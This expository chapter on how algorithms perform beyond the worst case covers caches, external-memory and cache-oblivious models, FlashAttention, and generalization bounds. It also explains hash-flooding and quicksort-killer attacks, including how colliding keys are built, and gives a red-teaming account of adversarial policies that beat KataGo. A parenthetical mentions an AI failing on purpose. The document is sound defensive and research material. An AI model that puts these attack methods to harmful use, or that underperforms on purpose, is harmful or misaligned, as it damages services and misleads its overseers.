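The simplex method and SAT solvers surprised theorists because real inputs are usually easier than the worst ones. Step counts can also mislead on ordinary inputs, because the unit-cost model counts every memory access as one step. Reading a number from main memory actually takes about a hundred times as long as reading it from the fastest cache, so two programs with the same step count can differ in speed by a factor of ten or more. Since 1988, theorists have had a model that counts memory traffic. It corrects many of these errors but omits other factors that affect running time.

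### The memory hierarchy

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Most processors have three levels of cache between the core and main memory. The cache sizes below are those of the Intel and ARM server processors in *Parallel O(√n) Overhead LSD Radix Sort* (2026), and the times are typical values, heavily rounded.

| Level | Size | Access time |
|---|---|---|
| First-level cache (L1) | 48 to 64 KB per core | 1 nanosecond |
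| Second-level cache (L2) | 1 to 1.25 MB per core | 4 nanoseconds |
| Third-level cache (L3) | 48 to 114 MB, shared | 10 to 40 nanoseconds |
| Main memory | hundreds of gigabytes | 100 nanoseconds |
| Solid-state disk | terabytes | 100,000 nanoseconds |

Main memory has grown much larger over the years, but its response time has hardly improved. *RAM and Cache Performance*, a 2010 lecture page from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, put the access time at 100 nanoseconds or more.

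A cache miss occurs when the processor needs data that a cache does not hold, so the data must come from a slower level of memory. The data arrives in a fixed-size block called a cache line, usually 64 bytes, which holds eight 8-byte numbers. Programs therefore benefit most from caches when they have good locality, meaning that they soon reuse the same data (temporal locality) or use data stored nearby (spatial locality).

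Adding up ten million numbers takes ten million additions whether they are in an array, which stores them side by side, or in a linked list, where each item contains the address of the next. If the list's items are scattered around main memory, fetching each one takes about 100 nanoseconds, so the whole sum takes about one second. The array needs only one cache line for every eight numbers, and the processor can fetch lines early because it can predict their addresses, so the sum should take roughly ten milliseconds. Sonntag and Colnet (2023) benchmarked several kinds of linked list against array-based alternatives in *RIP Linked List* and found that arrays were faster and used less memory in most cases.

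The order in which a program visits a matrix matters for the same reason. Most languages store a matrix row by row, so moving along a row uses every number in a cache line, while moving down a column uses one number and then jumps to another line. A well-known course example from Carnegie Mellon University compares two programs that copy a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and differ only in the order of their loops. On an Intel Core i7, copying row by row took 4.3 milliseconds, and copying column by column took 81.8 milliseconds, about 19 times as long.

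### Sorting experiments in the 1990s

LaMarca and Ladner (1999), in *The Influence of Caches on the Performance of Sorting*, tested whether instruction counts still ranked sorting algorithms correctly. A cache miss took 6 processor cycles on the VAX-11/780, a computer of the late 1970s, but 120 on the AlphaServer 8400. They sorted between 4,000 and 4,096,000 random 64-bit keys on a DEC Alphastation 250, whose second-level cache held 2 MB in blocks of four keys. For each algorithm, they counted every instruction, ran every memory access through a simulated cache, and took the median time of 15 runs.

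Radix sort had the lowest instruction count. It distributes keys into buckets by their digits, here 16 bits at a time, instead of comparing them. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of keys, so the algorithm takes linear time. But it writes to thousands of buckets in different parts of memory, and on large arrays it had slightly more than three cache misses per key, over twice as many as quicksort. At 4,096,000 keys, quicksort ran 24% faster although it executed more than three times as many instructions.

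A programmer could have predicted roughly how many cache misses a modified mergesort would save. The standard version merges short sorted lists into longer ones in repeated passes over the whole array. Each pass reads every key from one array and writes it to another. If a cache block holds B keys, each pass causes 2/B misses per key once the arrays are too big for the cache, or half a miss when B = 4. Sorting 4,096,000 keys takes 20 such passes after an initial one that causes a quarter of a miss per key, so the prediction is 10.25 misses per key. A "tiled" version first sorts pieces that fill half the cache and then needs only five passes over the full array, which reduces the prediction to 3. The predicted saving is 71%, and the simulated saving was 66%. The tiled version ran up to 55% faster with almost the same number of instructions.

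LaMarca and Ladner then replaced the last five passes with a single merge of all the pieces. This version executed at least 70% more instructions than the standard one but sorted up to 70% faster, with about one miss per key. They also sped up quicksort by sorting each small sublist immediately, whereas one of Sedgewick's refinements leaves them all for a final pass over the array. The final pass saves instructions, but by then the sublists have left the cache.

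Heapsort uses a binary heap, a tree in which no item is larger than its parent. Programs store the tree level by level in an array, with the children of item i at positions 2i and 2i + 1. Positions along a path down the tree soon become far apart, so in a large heap nearly every level causes a cache miss. LaMarca and Ladner gave each item four children and aligned the array so that all four were in the same cache block. This more than halved the misses, and heapsort ran 81% faster on the largest array.

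Big-O bounds were also a poor guide to the fastest way to build a heap. Robert Floyd's method takes O(n) steps in the worst case, while inserting the items one at a time takes O(n·log n). LaMarca and Ladner found that repeated insertion caused far fewer cache misses and was faster once the heap outgrew the cache. According to *Building a Heap*, a University of Washington lecture slide, repeated insertion takes O(n) steps in practice, so its O(n·log n) worst case seldom occurs.

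On four other computers, heapsort improved by a similar amount, but the benefit of tiled mergesort varied with cache size and with how the operating system placed data in memory.

### Heaps in 2026

The effect persists. Breitling, Groot Koerkamp and Williams (2026), in *SimdQuickHeap*, timed more than 20 priority queues, which are data structures that accept new items and return the smallest. The table gives the average time in nanoseconds to insert and remove one 8-byte number on an AMD server processor, for queues holding 1,024 to about 34 million numbers.

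| Structure | 1,024 | 1 million | 34 million | L2 misses per number at 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary heap | 27.4 | 104.2 | 439.6 | 13.26 |
| Heap with eight children per item | 25.7 | 73.4 | 297.7 | 8.27 |
| Fibonacci heap (Boost library) | 122.4 | 719.2 | 2,027.9 | 54.30 |
| QuickHeap (2010) | 57.7 | 82.3 | 97.2 | 0.07 |
| SimdQuickHeap | 23.5 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 0.11 |

From the smallest queue to the largest, log₂n rises from 10 to 25, so the binary heap would slow down by a factor of 2.5 if its running time were proportional to the number of comparisons. The measured slowdown was a factor of 16. Only the top 17 of the largest heap's 25 levels would fit in the second-level cache.

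Comparison counts also give the wrong ranking. The binary heap needs less than 1.1·log₂n comparisons per number and the eight-child heap about 2.7·log₂n, yet the eight-child heap was around 1.4 times as fast. It also has fewer levels to go through, so caches may not account for the whole difference. Fibonacci heaps have a better theoretical bound for insertion than binary heaps, constant time, but they link their items with pointers and were almost five times slower at the largest size. They were slower even with 1,024 numbers, when everything fits in the cache, so cache misses are only part of the explanation.

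The QuickHeap gives the clearest evidence about caches. It keeps numbers in unsorted buckets and splits the lowest bucket when it needs the smallest number, so it mostly reads and writes neighboring items in memory. With 1,024 numbers, it took twice as long as the binary heap, but with 34 million it took less than a quarter as long. SimdQuickHeap, a redesign by Breitling and colleagues, also uses instructions that process several numbers at once.

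Other hardware delays can look like cache effects. Guzmán (2026), in *bsort*, describes an algorithm that sorts keys one bit at a time and takes O(wn) steps for n keys of w bits. It beat the C++ library's sort on 8-bit keys but lost on longer keys, where Guzmán writes that its "theoretical superiority fails to materialize." Guzmán blames cache misses, unpredictable branches and the number of instructions. The high instruction count could be predicted from the formula, since sorting 64-bit keys takes 64 passes over the array, against about 26 for the library's method on 100 million keys. The claimed advantage treats w as a constant while n grows without limit, but n different keys need at least log₂n bits each, so wn is never smaller than n·log₂n unless keys repeat.

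### The external-memory model

Alok Aggarwal and Jeffrey Vitter published the external-memory model in 1988. It has a fast memory that holds M items and an unlimited slow one, and data move between them in blocks of B items. An algorithm's complexity in this model is the number of blocks it moves; computation doesn't count. Scanning n items in order takes n/B transfers, while visiting them in random order can take n.

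Sorting n items in this model takes

Θ((n/B)·log_(M/B)(n/B))

block transfers. The matching algorithm is a mergesort. It sorts pieces of size M in fast memory, then merges about M/B of them at a time, since it needs one block from each in fast memory. Each pass reads and writes n/B blocks, and the logarithm is the number of passes. Suppose there are 10^12 keys on disk, with room for 10^9 in memory and 1,000 in a block. The first pass makes 1,000 sorted pieces. As M/B is a million, one more pass can merge them all, whereas merging two at a time would take ten more.

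Searching gives an even simpler example. A balanced binary tree with 10^9 keys has about 30 levels, since 2^30 is slightly more than 10^9. If each item is in a different disk block, a search takes about 30 reads. A B-tree stores many keys in each block. If each block has, for example, 256 branches, four levels are enough, since 256^4 is about 4.3 × 10^9, and a search takes about four reads. At 100 microseconds per read, a search takes about 3 milliseconds in the binary tree and 0.4 milliseconds in the B-tree. Choosing among 256 branches takes eight comparisons, so four levels take 32. That is close to the binary tree's 30, so the two trees are about equal under the unit-cost model.

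Rudolf Bayer and Edward McCreight devised the B-tree around 1970, long before the model existed, and databases and file systems still use it. Engineers had already adopted the design when theorists explained it.

The model fits disks better than caches. LaMarca and Ladner point out that a disk transfer takes so much longer than an instruction that it is reasonable to ignore computation, but a cache miss is not slow enough to justify this. A program can also control which disk blocks stay in memory, while the hardware controls what stays in a cache.

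### Cache-oblivious algorithms

A program designed for particular values of M and B may suit only one machine, and only one level of its memory. In 1999 Matteo Frigo, Charles Leiserson, Harald Prokop and Sridhar Ramachandran proposed cache-oblivious algorithms, which don't use M or B but still have good transfer bounds for all values of both. Most are recursive. To transpose a large matrix, for example, one can split it into quarters and keep splitting the quarters. At some point the pieces fit in the cache, whatever its size. Because the analysis applies to any M and B, it covers every level of the memory hierarchy at once.

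In *SquareSort*, Koucký and Matějka (2024) tested this approach on sorting. Their algorithm arranges n items in a square of √n columns, sorts each column, moves the items so that each new column covers its own range of values, and sorts the columns again. Like FunnelSort, the best earlier cache-oblivious method, it matches the optimal sorting bound up to a constant factor if M is at least B². But in main memory, the C++ library's sort was about twice as fast as SquareSort and four times as fast as FunnelSort.

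The library's sort, which is mainly quicksort, has a worse transfer bound, with log₂(n/M) in place of the logarithm to base M/B. But when an array is only 30 times larger than the cache, log₂(n/M) is about 5, so a better bound can save few transfers and constant factors matter more. Koucký and Matějka also sorted data on disk with 8 GB of main memory. The library's sort slowed sharply once the array reached about a billion 8-byte numbers and no longer fit in memory. The cache-oblivious methods slowed at smaller sizes because they need a second array. Koucký and Matějka call their contribution "mostly conceptual."

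A program can ignore M and B and still be fast. QuickHeap and SimdQuickHeap are cache-oblivious too, and SimdQuickHeap was the fastest structure that Breitling and colleagues tested at 34 million numbers. They also timed a sequence heap, which has an optimal transfer bound. Ignoring constants, that bound is about a fifth of QuickHeap's for their largest queue and second-level cache, but the sequence heap took 117 nanoseconds per number and the original QuickHeap took 97. The model correctly ranks both far ahead of the binary heap but gets the order of the two wrong, because both have so few misses that other work takes most of the time.

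### Which page to evict

When a cache is full, it must evict a block of data, which the theory calls a page, before it can load another. The rule for choosing which page to evict is called a replacement policy. LRU (least recently used) evicts the page that has gone longest without a request. FIFO (first in, first out) evicts the page that arrived earliest, even if the program uses it constantly. In practice, LRU usually has fewer misses than FIFO.

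Ordinary worst-case analysis cannot distinguish between deterministic cache policies. If a cache holds k pages and a program uses k + 1, an opponent can always request the one missing page, so every deterministic policy has a miss rate of 100%. In 1985 Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan instead compared policies with the optimal one, which knows all future requests and evicts the page whose next request is furthest away. On the opponent's sequence, the optimal policy misses at most once in k requests. A policy's competitive ratio is the smallest c such that its misses never exceed c times the optimum, apart from a fixed constant. Sleator and Tarjan proved that the ratio is k for both LRU (least recently used) and FIFO (first in, first out), and that no deterministic policy has a lower one. For a cache of 10,000 pages, the theorem guarantees only that LRU has at most about 10,000 times as many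 misses as the optimum, and it gives no reason to prefer LRU to FIFO.

Sleator and Tarjan's more useful result compares caches of different sizes. LRU with k pages has at most k/(k − h + 1) times as many misses as the optimum with h pages, again apart from a constant. If h is half of k, the factor is about 2. This is why cache-oblivious analysis can assume perfect replacement and still apply to LRU, up to a constant factor.

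Susanne Albers, Lene Favrholdt and Oliver Giel separated LRU from FIFO by adding locality to the model. They considered sequences in which any w consecutive requests involve at most f(w) different pages. If f(w) is √w, rounded up, then 10,000 consecutive requests involve at most 100 pages. For any f that levels off in a suitable way, they proved that an opponent can force every deterministic policy to a miss rate of at least

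α = (k − 1)/(f⁻¹(k + 1) − 2)

where f⁻¹(k + 1) is the length of the shortest stretch of requests that may include k + 1 different pages. LRU never exceeds this rate, but for some choices of f and k, FIFO does. LRU does well because it evicts a page only after the program has requested k others since that page's last use, and locality makes such stretches long. For the square-root f, the shortest stretch is k² + 1, so α = 1/(k + 1). With 10,000 pages, that is a miss rate of about 0.01%. (*Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* gives a looser limit of 1%.)

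Users can measure f by recording a program's requests, unlike the noise in smoothed analysis. But f depends on the worst stretch of the recording, so one burst of scattered requests can make the bound too loose to be useful, and later requests may be less local than the recorded ones. Some ordinary programs also have poor locality. For example, a program that repeatedly scans an array slightly larger than the cache makes LRU miss every page, because LRU always evicts the page that the scan will need soonest.

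### Attention in language models

Memory traffic also determines the speed of attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. For each of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the model has three lists of d numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies every query by every key to get an N × N table of scores, turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1 (softmax), and uses the weights to average the values. The standard program writes the whole table to the graphics processor's main memory and reads it back for the next step. With 100,000 tokens, 2-byte numbers and d = 128, the table takes 20 GB, while the queries take only 26 MB.

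In 2022 Tri Dao, Daniel Fu and colleagues published FlashAttention, which never stores the full table. *AVO* (2026) explains that FlashAttention processes the keys in blocks and keeps a running maximum and a running sum for each row. If the largest score so far is 2 and the next block contains a 5, the program multiplies its previous totals by e^(−3), so the final answer is the same as with the full table, apart from rounding. Training uses the weights a second time, and FlashAttention recalculates them, which takes more arithmetic but avoids reading them from main memory.

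The argument for FlashAttention uses the external-memory model, where M is the capacity of the small on-chip memory. The standard program moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers. FlashAttention can hold about M/d keys at a time, so it needs Nd/M rounds, each of which reads all the queries, for a total on the order of N²d²/M. With d = 64 and M around 100,000, that is about 24 times less than N², ignoring constants. In Dao and colleagues' test of a GPT-2 model on an Nvidia A100 processor, memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, a factor of nine. Arithmetic rose by 13%, but the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

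The main bottleneck has changed on later processors. The matrix-multiplication units on Nvidia's B200 run 2.25 times faster than those on the earlier H100, but the on-chip memory bandwidth and the number of units that calculate exponentials are the same. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the algorithm for this imbalance. On the B200, exponentials for softmax limit the speed of the forward pass, which produces the output, and on-chip memory traffic limits the backward pass, which training also requires. The 2022 analysis counts only transfers between main memory and the chip, so it includes neither limit. The new version calculates some exponentials with a cubic polynomial on units that would otherwise be idle, and has pairs of processing blocks share data to reduce on-chip memory traffic.

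*FlashAttention-4* reaches up to 1,605 trillion operations per second, 71% of the processor's maximum. In the forward pass it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library, though newer versions of cuDNN have adopted many of its techniques and now perform similarly. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) replaced the running maximum with a fixed number where possible, which removes the repeated rescaling. Across 24 test cases on a B200, their version was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, but it was 1.5% slower in the forward pass of causal attention, in which each token uses only itself and the tokens before it.

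## Hash tables, sorting and Go programs: worst cases chosen by an opponent

The simplex method's bad cases are so rare in practice that users can ignore them, because nobody chooses the data to slow the method down. But anyone can send data to a web server, including someone who wants to slow it down. For programs like this, the worst-case bound can accurately predict running time, even when the worst case would almost never arise by chance.

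### The two costs of a hash table

A hash table stores items under keys, such as usernames, so that programs can find them quickly. A hash function turns each key into a number, and the remainder after dividing it by the number of buckets determines the key's bucket. Keys that land in the same bucket collide, and the table keeps them in a list. Before adding a key, the program compares it with every key already in its bucket to check for duplicates.

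Suppose a program puts 100,000 keys into 100,000 buckets. If the hash function scatters the keys as if at random, a new key finds half a key in its bucket on average, so filling the table takes about 50,000 comparisons. If all the keys collide, the second key needs one comparison, the third needs two, and the total is

1 + 2 + … + 99,999 = 4,999,950,000

or about 100,000 times as many. In general, the cost of adding a key is constant on typical keys, while the total for n colliding keys is about n²/2. The chance that 100,000 random keys would all land in one bucket is about 1 in 10^499,995.

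### Complexity attacks

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an opponent can produce such keys with little effort. Their paper named these attacks, but the idea was older. *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, by Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet, traces it to a 1998 magazine article in which the programmer Solar Designer described the problem in a tool for detecting network scans.

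Perl's hash function read a string one character at a time, updating a 32-bit number with each character. Crosby and Wallach looked for eight-letter strings that returned this number to its starting value of zero. They found 46 in half an hour on a 450 MHz processor. Any three joined together also give zero, which makes 46³ = 97,336 colliding strings. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to insert 90,000 such strings into a hash table. Perl 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, inserted the same strings in less than two seconds, but took 6,838 seconds for strings designed to collide in its own function.

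They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. Bro took 44.5 minutes to process about 64,000 attack packets and 0.86 minutes to process the same number of random ones. When packets arrived live at 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem can carry, Bro fell behind and missed up to 71% of the traffic, which could have hidden a second attack. The web cache Squid slowed down much less, taking 38% longer to load 143,000 chosen addresses than random ones.

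Perl's developers changed their hash function in 2003. According to *Denial of service via hash collisions* (Edge, 2012), Crosby also alerted Python's developers, who made no change at the time, partly because nobody had pointed out an easy way for an attacker to control the keys. Web frameworks provided an easy way because they automatically put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table, so one request can contain tens of thousands of keys chosen by an attacker.

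Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde demonstrated this in December 2011. PHP's hash function multiplies the running total by 33 and adds the code of the next character. The pair "Ez" contributes 69 × 33 + 122 and the pair "FY" contributes 70 × 33 + 89. Both equal 2,399, so one pair can replace the other anywhere in a string without changing the hash. Choosing either pair at each of 17 positions gives 2^17 = 131,072 colliding strings of 34 characters each. The table shows the damage reported in their advisory, n.runs' *Denial of Service through hash table multi-collisions* (2011).

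| Platform | Size of one request | Processor time to read it | Bandwidth that keeps one core busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP 5 | 8 MB | about 4 hours | 70 to 100 kbit/s |
| Java (Tomcat server) | 2 MB | about 44 minutes | 6 kbit/s |
| Python (Plone framework) | 1 MB | about 7 minutes | 20 kbit/s |
| Ruby frameworks | 2 MB | about 6 hours | 0.85 kbit/s |

PHP servers usually stop reading a request after 30 or 60 seconds, so an attacker would have had to keep sending new ones. The bandwidth figure allows for this. In *Hash collision security issue (now public)*, on the Python developers' mailing list, Reedy (2011) correctly observed that the quadratic case should arise with many keys only "if done intentionally," which had also been true in 2003.

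### Hash functions with a secret key

Larry Carter and Mark Wegman had published a remedy called universal hashing in 1979. When the program starts, it picks its hash function at random from a large family in which any two different keys collide under only a small fraction of the functions, ideally at most 1 in n for a table with n buckets. An opponent's 100,000 keys form about five billion pairs. If each pair collides with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, the expected number of colliding pairs is at most 50,000. This is about what typical keys would produce, and the theorem guarantees it on average for any set of keys.

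The guarantee holds only if the opponent chooses the keys without knowing which function the program picked. Crosby and Wallach recommended a universal function that multiplies each part of the key by a secret random number and adds the results. They also tested a faster universal function in Perl, which changed the running time of two test programs by at most 10% in either direction.

Aumasson and Bernstein (2012), in *SipHash*, doubted that the precondition would hold in practice. Looking up a string takes slightly longer if its bucket already contains another string, so an attacker who can time lookups can tell when two strings collide. With 100,000 buckets, finding a collision takes about 100,000 guesses. If the strings m and m′ collide under the multiply-and-add function, then adding any multiple of m′ − m to m gives another string in the same bucket. A moderate number of guesses therefore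 reveals enough about the secret numbers for the attacker to compute any number of collisions, and the work goes back to n²/2. The theorem still holds for keys chosen in advance, but these keys depend on what the attacker has learned.

Some of the fixes made after 2011 were weaker still. Python added an optional random key in 2012, but Aumasson and Bernstein could recover the key from two outputs of the hash function. oCERT, which coordinated security reports for open-source software, listed Ruby 1.9 as unaffected because its hash function was already randomized (oCERT 2011). It later reported predictable collisions in that function too (oCERT 2012).

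SipHash is a fast keyed hash function meant to withstand an opponent who adapts. Its 128-bit key should make the output for a new string unpredictable even to someone who has seen the outputs for many others. An attacker can still find collisions by trial and error, but finding 100,000 strings that share one bucket in a table of 100,000 buckets would mean trying about ten billion strings. Nobody has proved that SipHash is this unpredictable; the evidence is that attempts to break it have failed. Its users give up a proved guarantee with a fragile precondition for an unproved one that is meant to hold even if the opponent learns much more.

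Ruby's developers adopted SipHash in 2012, and Python's made it the default in 2014. Changing the languages made sense because application programmers could not have found every exposed table. Edge quotes the developer Paul McMillan, who named dozens of vulnerable parts of Python's standard library, from email to file compression, and called the full list "impossibly large."

### An opponent inside the sort

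Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, puts smaller items on one side of it and larger ones on the other, and sorts each side the same way. With random pivots it takes about 1.39·n·log₂n comparisons on average, or 2.3 million for 100,000 items. If every pivot is close to the smallest remaining item, each round removes only one or two items, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n². *Killing Quicksort* (research!rsc, 2008) explains that most people treat quicksort as an n·log n algorithm, although most versions make no random choices and so depend on the input being random enough.

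*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes a program that constructs a bad input while the sort is running. The standard C routine, qsort, compares items only by calling a function supplied by the program that uses it, so that program can choose the values during the sort. McIlroy's program starts with every value undecided. When qsort compares two undecided items, the program fixes one of them, preferably the pivot, at a value above all those already fixed but below everything undecided. The pivot is then smaller than nearly all the remaining items. The finished values form an ordinary list that will slow down the same version of qsort whenever someone sorts it.

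This forced the version in Digital Unix to make n²/4 comparisons. For 100,000 items that is 2.5 billion, around 1,100 times the average for random pivots. A version that used the median of three items as its pivot did no better, and one that examined more items before choosing its pivot still needed 0.088n² comparisons.

Random pivots don't help against this opponent. A comment in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program based on McIlroy's, gives 8,388,649 comparisons for 4,096 items with random pivots, which is almost exactly n²/2. The average would be about 68,000. The theorem about random pivots assumes the list is fixed before the sort picks its pivots, but McIlroy's program sets the values afterward. Sorting the finished list again with new random pivots would almost certainly be fast.

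Introsort, which David Musser published in 1997, protects against such inputs without needing a secret. It runs quicksort but tracks how deeply it has split the list, and if the splitting goes too deep, it switches to a method such as heapsort that never takes more than about n·log n steps. The OpenBSD comment lists 151,580 comparisons for introsort on McIlroy's input. That is about twice quicksort's average, but the n·log n bound holds for every list. Common C++ libraries use introsort. Java's standard hash table has had a similar fallback since 2014. It converts overfull buckets into balanced trees, which are quick to search even if all the keys collide.

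### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit as training continues without limit, but KataGo's training was finite.

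*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its moves but could not see the network's weights. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. Once a simple rule kept KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

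Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the program with that rule. This took 2,223 days of computing on a V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. The table gives results against KataGo without the passing rule, by the number of positions searched per move.

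| Positions searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching ten million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker generally plays badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

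### Later defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched just 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against newer KataGo networks and two other defenses. In one, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

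| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used variations on the ring. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions.

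The defenses made attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. The 42% in the table required an attacker trained with 26% of the defender's computation. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, but newly trained attackers always got past the defenses. The latest network they tested was from May 2024, and its developer had already added positions from two of their attacks to its training. Later networks may be harder to beat, but no theorem comparable to the one for introsort limits how badly they can play.

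KataGo's win rate against ordinary opponents was an accurate measure of its strength in ordinary games. It was useless for predicting the result against a program trained to find KataGo's mistakes, just as the odds of 1 in 10^499,995 were useless for predicting how Perl would handle chosen keys. A frequency describes a particular source of inputs, and an opponent is a different source. (KataGo was at least trying to win; an AI system that failed on purpose would raise further problems.)

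### When nobody is searching

Most deployed algorithms never face an opponent. A company that sorts its own invoices is not at risk from McIlroy's program, so the average case predicts its running times better than the worst case does. Even exposed programs may go unharmed for years. Edge thought attackers had probably not exploited the hash table flaw widely between 2003 and 2011, because otherwise fixes would have come sooner. Limits on input can also make an attack pointless. The web server Apache accepts only 100 header fields per request by default, and 100² steps take almost no time.

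This objection holds as long as the source of the inputs stays the same, but that source can change without any change to the algorithm, as it did when programmers began to fill Python's hash table with form data from strangers. The people who wrote the table could not have foreseen every use of it, and many who built websites on it did not know it was there. Rare inputs can also occur without an opponent. McIlroy mentions that production versions of quicksort had taken quadratic time in real applications.

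Whether a defense is worth using also depends on how much computation it needs. A keyed hash function or a depth check in a sort needs little, so it is worth having even if an attack is unlikely. The known defenses for Go programs need a great deal and still fail, so users have to judge how likely someone is to look for a weakness. The lack of known attacks on KataGo from 2019 to 2022 would have been poor evidence for that judgment, because a search using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training found one.

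## Generalization bounds and the error of neural networks on new data

Generalization theory covers the case where new inputs come from the same source as the training data. This is easier than the case KataGo failed on, where the inputs came from an opponent trained to beat it. The theorems give upper bounds on how much worse a trained model can do on new examples than on its training examples. The classical bounds for neural networks are true but uninformative, because they are far above 100%. Since 2017 researchers have proved much tighter bounds, mostly for compressed or randomized versions of the networks, but they disagree about whether these bounds explain why neural networks work.

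### Uniform convergence

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the network's mistakes on labeled examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time. The training error is the share of these examples that the trained network gets wrong, and the true error is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error, so a network with a training error of 2% and a true error of 10% has a gap of eight percentage points.

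The theory's main precondition is that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Suppose someone fixes a classifier before looking at m examples. Its mistakes on them then behave like tosses of a biased coin, and with probability at least 1 − δ its true error exceeds its error on the examples by at most

√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is 1.2 points.

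This formula does not apply to a trained network's error on its own training examples, because training picks the network to fit them. With enough candidates, some will fit the examples by luck. The classical solution is uniform convergence, which means the error on the sample is close to the true error for every classifier in a class at once. The guarantee then covers whichever classifier training picks from that class.

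How many examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis: the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of judging mangoes by color and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a simple classifier is a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. Lines can separate three points that are not in a row in all eight possible ways, but they cannot separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. For any distribution, the gap is then at most a constant times

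√((d + ln(1/δ))/m)

With 1,000 mangoes, the main term √(d/m) is about 0.055. For neural networks, the VC dimension d grows with the number of parameters. If d is one million and m is 50,000, the main term is √20, or about 4.5. Ignoring the constant, the theorem then guarantees that the true error exceeds the training error by at most 450 percentage points, which is true but vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

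People often misread a vacuous upper bound as a prediction that a model will fail on new data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) quotes a well-known textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly." But many neural networks with no training error generalize well.

### Networks that memorize random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues reported the best-known experiment on this problem in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They trained several networks normally, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. Random labels bear no relation to the images, so the accuracy of networks trained on them had to be about 10% on new images. The table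 shows results without added techniques to prevent memorization.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly with the same training settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They could also fit images of pure noise. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a bigger Inception network learned 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

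The experiment refuted the inference that the gap on real images is small because the network's design, or the way SGD trains it, leaves it unable to memorize. The two Inception runs had the same design, parameter count, images and training method, but the gap rose from 14 points with real labels to 90 with random ones, so none of these shared features can explain the difference. A bound calculated only from those features must be at least 90 points, since it has to cover the run with random labels.

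This rules out useful bounds from the VC dimension and from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. It also rules out useful bounds from uniform stability, which limits how much one training example can affect the result whatever the labels are. Explicit regularization, such as penalizing large weights, does not explain the networks' accuracy on new data either. It improved accuracy on real images by a few points but usually did not stop memorization, although Alexnet with this penalty failed to fit the random labels.

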